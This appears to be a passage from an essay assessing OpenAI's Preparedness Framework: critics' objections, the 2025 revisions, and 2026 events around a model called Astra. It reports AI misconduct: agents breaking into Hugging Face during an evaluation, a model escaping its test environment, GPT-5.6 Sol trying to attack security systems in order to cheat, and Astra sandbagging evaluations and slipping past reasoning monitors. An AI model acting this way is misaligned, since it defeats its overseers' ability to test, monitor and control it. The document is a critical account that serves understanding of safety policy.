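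Zvi objected most strongly to the development rule, under which OpenAI may continue work on a model with "critical" abilities if mitigations bring the remaining risk down to "high". He replied "No no no no no!" and argued that a developer that stops at "critical" has already built a critically dangerous model, and that training itself may be unsafe by then. He wanted OpenAI to stop when further training might plausibly take a model to that level. The Federation of American Scientists similarly recommended that developers not train or even possess a model that is close to being able to steal its own weights, because the developer's other mitigations no longer work once a model escapes.

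In OpenAI's partial defense, its rule also applies when the company forecasts that a model will become "critical", and the mitigations must be in place by the time it does. Zvi welcomed the forecasting. But early warning only helps if the mitigations work, and the critics had good reason to want a limit that did not depend on mitigations, particularly for the risk of a model stealing itself.

### Self-interest and distraction

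Some of the October press coverage focused more on why OpenAI wanted the team than on how it would work. In *OpenAI Team Tasked With Stopping AI From Triggering Nuclear Armageddon*, an article for the news site Futurism, Al-Sibai found it ironic that a company making large profits from AI was promising to prevent the worst things AI could do. She wrote that building smarter AI did not seem a great way to make sure that AI doesn't end the world. She also complained that OpenAI had not explained how it planned to prevent such harms.

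The complaint about missing detail was fair, and the Preparedness Framework (Beta) later supplied much of that detail. The charge of irony is weaker, because the developer of a dangerous product is an obvious party to test it and would deserve more blame if it did not. Al-Sibai's objection to building the technology at all is more serious. It is close to Soares's, and no policy for testing models can resolve it.

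GZERO Media's *OpenAI vs. catastrophic AI* applauded OpenAI for trying to keep its products from becoming a nuclear threat, but said the new team also signaled to regulators that OpenAI was responsible and already regulating itself, while Altman toured the world lobbying for AI rules that suited him. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the outlet that he believed Altman was serious about averting disaster, and that he did not expect self-regulation to deter governments from regulating AI. The Biden administration had begun with voluntary commitments in July and was already turning them into legal obligations.

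In December, Madry told Axios that he hoped every AI company would do "some form of this", and that the approach could be a model for regulation. His comments are consistent with both a sincere wish for higher standards and an attempt to get governments to adopt OpenAI's own rules. The Federation of American Scientists was more worried than Reiners that such policies would make legislation seem less urgent, and insisted that private promises could not replace public policy.

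Other critics, including some AI researchers, said that the focus on big, frightening risks let companies distract people from harm that AI was already doing, IBJ reported in December. They were criticizing the industry in general, but the complaint also applied to Preparedness, which focused on catastrophic risks. OpenAI could point out that its Safety Systems team worked on existing problems such as racist bias, and that Preparedness wasn't taking many people away from that work. Even at the size Madry hoped for, Preparedness would only have matched the other two safety teams, according to Axios. But a small team whose mandate includes nuclear weapons can still attract a lot of public attention, which may leave less for existing problems.

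Madry addressed a related dispute between "doomers", who fear that AI can already outstrip human intelligence, and "accelerationists", who want to remove all barriers to its development. He told IBJ that he found the framing of acceleration and deceleration "extremely simplistic", because AI has many benefits but people have to work to secure them and to prevent the harms. That is a sensible answer to someone who wants only speed or only caution, but it does not address the complaint from researchers about distraction, because they were asking which harms a company should work on first.

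## What later events show about the disputed points

In 2023, readers could only guess what OpenAI would do if its safety tests interfered with a launch. The first test case was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

### Whether findings can delay a release

The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the May date and that some safety staff felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet it. One of the Post's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. According to the article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees.

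OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on its safety process, though it admitted the launch had been stressful. A representative of the Preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that this was "just not the best way to do it".

Both sides agree that the tests took one week but disagree about whether the short schedule made them worse. The representative said the team had done dry runs and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also said that in April he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

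Under this plan, a bad result could have changed what OpenAI released in May, but probably not the date. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that it would have limited time to analyze the results. Staff expected GPT-4o to pass, so the episode shows more about how carefully OpenAI followed its process than about whether its leaders would have accepted bad news. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days.

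On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "critical" cybersecurity rating for a model called Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

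OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time it had given any model that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build working attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen those flaws in training, so it assembled 20 newer ones. While working on them, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

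OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It says it delayed "parts of Astra's development and release", but it hasn't published the original schedule, so outsiders can't tell how long the findings delayed it. This is still the best evidence that test results can delay a release, and it counts against the commenter's fear in 2023 that safety staff would be "just along for the ride". It doesn't show that test results can stop a release, because OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decision and there is no public sign that it disagreed with its advisers about Astra.

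### Where the 2026 pauses came from

OpenAI also paused several other kinds of work that summer and autumn. Most of these pauses followed security incidents, so the framework cannot be credited with all of them. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. The table draws on *Path to Astra* and two other posts, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from rewards.

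| What OpenAI paused | When | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the break-in, with workloads resuming one by one | The break-in |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra | For two weeks after the break-in | The break-in |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | From 7 August | A possible "critical" rating |
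| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both the break-in and the evidence about Astra |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |

Press accounts differ because they describe different pauses. Axios linked the slowdown of Astra to the framework, while *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the wider pause to a model's escape from its test environment.

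The April 2025 version of the framework restricts development when a model reaches "critical" or is likely to. If safeguards fail, it only requires OpenAI to review them. OpenAI therefore did more than its own rules required after the Hugging Face break-in, and again in September. This is an encouraging sign of its willingness to stop work, but it also means that the framework did not provide for the danger that led to most of the stoppages.

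Forecasting was one of the Preparedness team's original tasks. In the second of the Beta's two worked examples, the team projects that a model still in training will reach "critical" in cybersecurity within six months, and OpenAI halts training until it has mitigations. In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI reached its conclusion after a few days of tests on an existing model. It may have had earlier, unpublished forecasts.

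The break-in is harder to excuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had mainly monitored large training runs and models that its own staff were using, and did not monitor some other runs with tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

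The clearest test of the team's influence would be a case where OpenAI's leaders wanted to release a model against the SAG's advice. If OpenAI published its internal records of the group's decisions and reasoning on Astra, along with the original release date, outsiders could at least see whether the advisers had asked for a longer delay than they got.

### What happened to the categories

OpenAI had changed much of the 2023 policy by the time it tested Astra. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous abilities into tracked and research categories. OpenAI measures the tracked ones before major releases and prepares safeguards for them. For the research categories, it promises only to develop threat models and tests, and to share summaries where feasible.

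| October 2023 post | December 2023 Beta | April 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| CBRN threats | CBRN | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological moved to research |
| Individualized persuasion | Persuasion | Dropped |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Model autonomy | AI self-improvement tracked; replication and long-range autonomy moved to research |

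Only cybersecurity kept its place unchanged. Under the Beta, a model that could copy itself and survive without much human instruction was rated "critical", but the new version has no threshold for replication. OpenAI said that its account of how replication would cause severe harm was not yet mature enough, and that it might track replication later.

Persuasion no longer appears on either list. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is more precise than the Beta's "many individuals". OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not say which ones it failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions,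 and said it would deal with persuasion through its ban on using its products for political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed to the Beta's own "critical" level, a model that can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI had described such a model there as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", so it is hard to see how it could fail the test of severity.

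OpenAI's best argument is probably the last criterion, since propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it. But that argument relies on familiar forms of persuasion, and the Beta's top level was meant for superhuman persuasion. Experiments could settle part of this. The Beta had proposed several, including a test of whether a model could get OpenAI's own employees to run code with a hidden backdoor. If the best models did no better than a skilled human at such tasks, OpenAI's decision to drop the category would look reasonable for now. Because of that decision, however, its framework no longer requires it to test for this.

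### Astra under the old rule and the new one

The second version also removed the "low" and "medium" levels, because they "were not operationally involved" in the Preparedness work. That is an odd description of "medium", which was the highest level at which the Beta allowed a release. Zvi regretted the removal because his numerical scale had helped him compare models that were all below the threshold for danger.

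Under the new rule, OpenAI may release a model rated "high" or "critical" if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI no longer has to rate the model separately with those safeguards in place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the second version, praised that version's clearer thinking about how tests and mitigations fit together. But it argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked.

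The second version lowered one of the thresholds for "critical" in cybersecurity, from exploiting flaws in "all software projects" to exploiting them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". This is close to what Zvi had asked for in 2023. OpenAI's published evidence for Astra mostly concerns a browser and an operating system, so Astra might have reached only "high" under the old wording.

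Either rating would have triggered the Beta's limit on releases. To release the model, OpenAI would have had to rerun its hacking tests with the safeguards in place and conclude that the risk had fallen to "medium", where a model makes attackers perhaps twice as productive. OpenAI might have argued that the safeguards reduced the risk that far. In a set of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and the Beta allowed for restricted access as a mitigation. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) pointed out that the limits would also block some legitimate work by defenders.

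So the Beta would not necessarily have kept Astra off the market, but it would have required OpenAI to commit to a specific rating that outsiders could dispute. Such a rating is much easier to check than a judgment that the risk is "sufficiently" low.

The evidence about what Astra might do on its own initiative is mixed. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But Astra is harder to monitor, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). When testers pushed it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. This weakens every test result that depends on the model trying its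 best, although OpenAI mostly saw the behavior when it had told Astra to evade monitoring.

Zvi had also warned that a model might pass from "high" to "critical" with little notice. OpenAI first released a model it treated as "high" in cybersecurity in February 2026, and six months later it could not rule out that Astra was "critical". OpenAI had written in the second version of the framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached "critical". It had also promised to halt further development of a "critical" model until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level.

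OpenAI kept that promise only in part, or only on a generous reading. On 7 August it listed new controls and let the Astra work that met them continue, so it presumably regarded those controls as the missing standard. But it was writing the rules for a "critical" model after it already had the model, which the 2025 text was meant to prevent.

### The unfinished rewrite

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. That day it published a companion document on how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. On 18 August, it said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. Its new rules would cover training as well as release, and it planned to involve outside organizations.

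On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

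By November, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. It had also built a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds. Both measures improve on the Beta, which did not count use by OpenAI's own staff as deployment. OpenAI does not seem to have published a finished replacement for the framework by early December, so its practice is ahead of its written policy. Outsiders will be able to judge the replacement by whether it sets a standard for "critical" safeguards in advance, and whether anyone could tell if OpenAI failed to meet it.

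### Who runs Preparedness

The team had several heads in its first three years. OpenAI moved Madry from the team to another research role in July 2024 (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and held the post until early 2025. OpenAI then said that Sandhini Agarwal, who led the SAG, was in effect running all the governance work. OpenAI appointed Dylan Scandinaro as head of Preparedness in February 2026, apparently after the post had been vacant for most of a year.

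In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI reportedly described this as streamlining before its stock market listing. A spokesperson then said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain, "our head of safety".

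The news sites that had repeated the story handled the denial differently. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for inaccurate information and reported that Scandinaro was no longer head of Preparedness, which it understood to be the only change to the team. Constantin (2026) added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* but left the original article unchanged. She noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and that nobody disputed that senior staff were now responsible for separate subjects.

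The two sides therefore agree that the work continues and that OpenAI has divided it by subject, but they disagree about whether the people doing it still form a team. The testing continued after the supposed closure. About a week later, OpenAI found that Astra might be "critical", and in September it still referred to its "preparedness evaluation" of the model. A 2026 job advertisement for a threat modeler also used the Preparedness name, though it may predate the change.

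The work that belongs to no single subject may have been lost. In the Beta, OpenAI made one team responsible for spotting unknown dangers and for a combined monthly report to the leadership and the board. The three subjects in OpenAI's denial are the three tracked categories of 2025. OpenAI did not say who now looks for dangers outside them, and in the statement it mentioned a head of safety but no head of Preparedness.

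Later reporting does not seem to have resolved the dispute. OpenAI could resolve it without revealing anything sensitive by naming the team's leader and saying whether the board still receives a single report covering all the risks.
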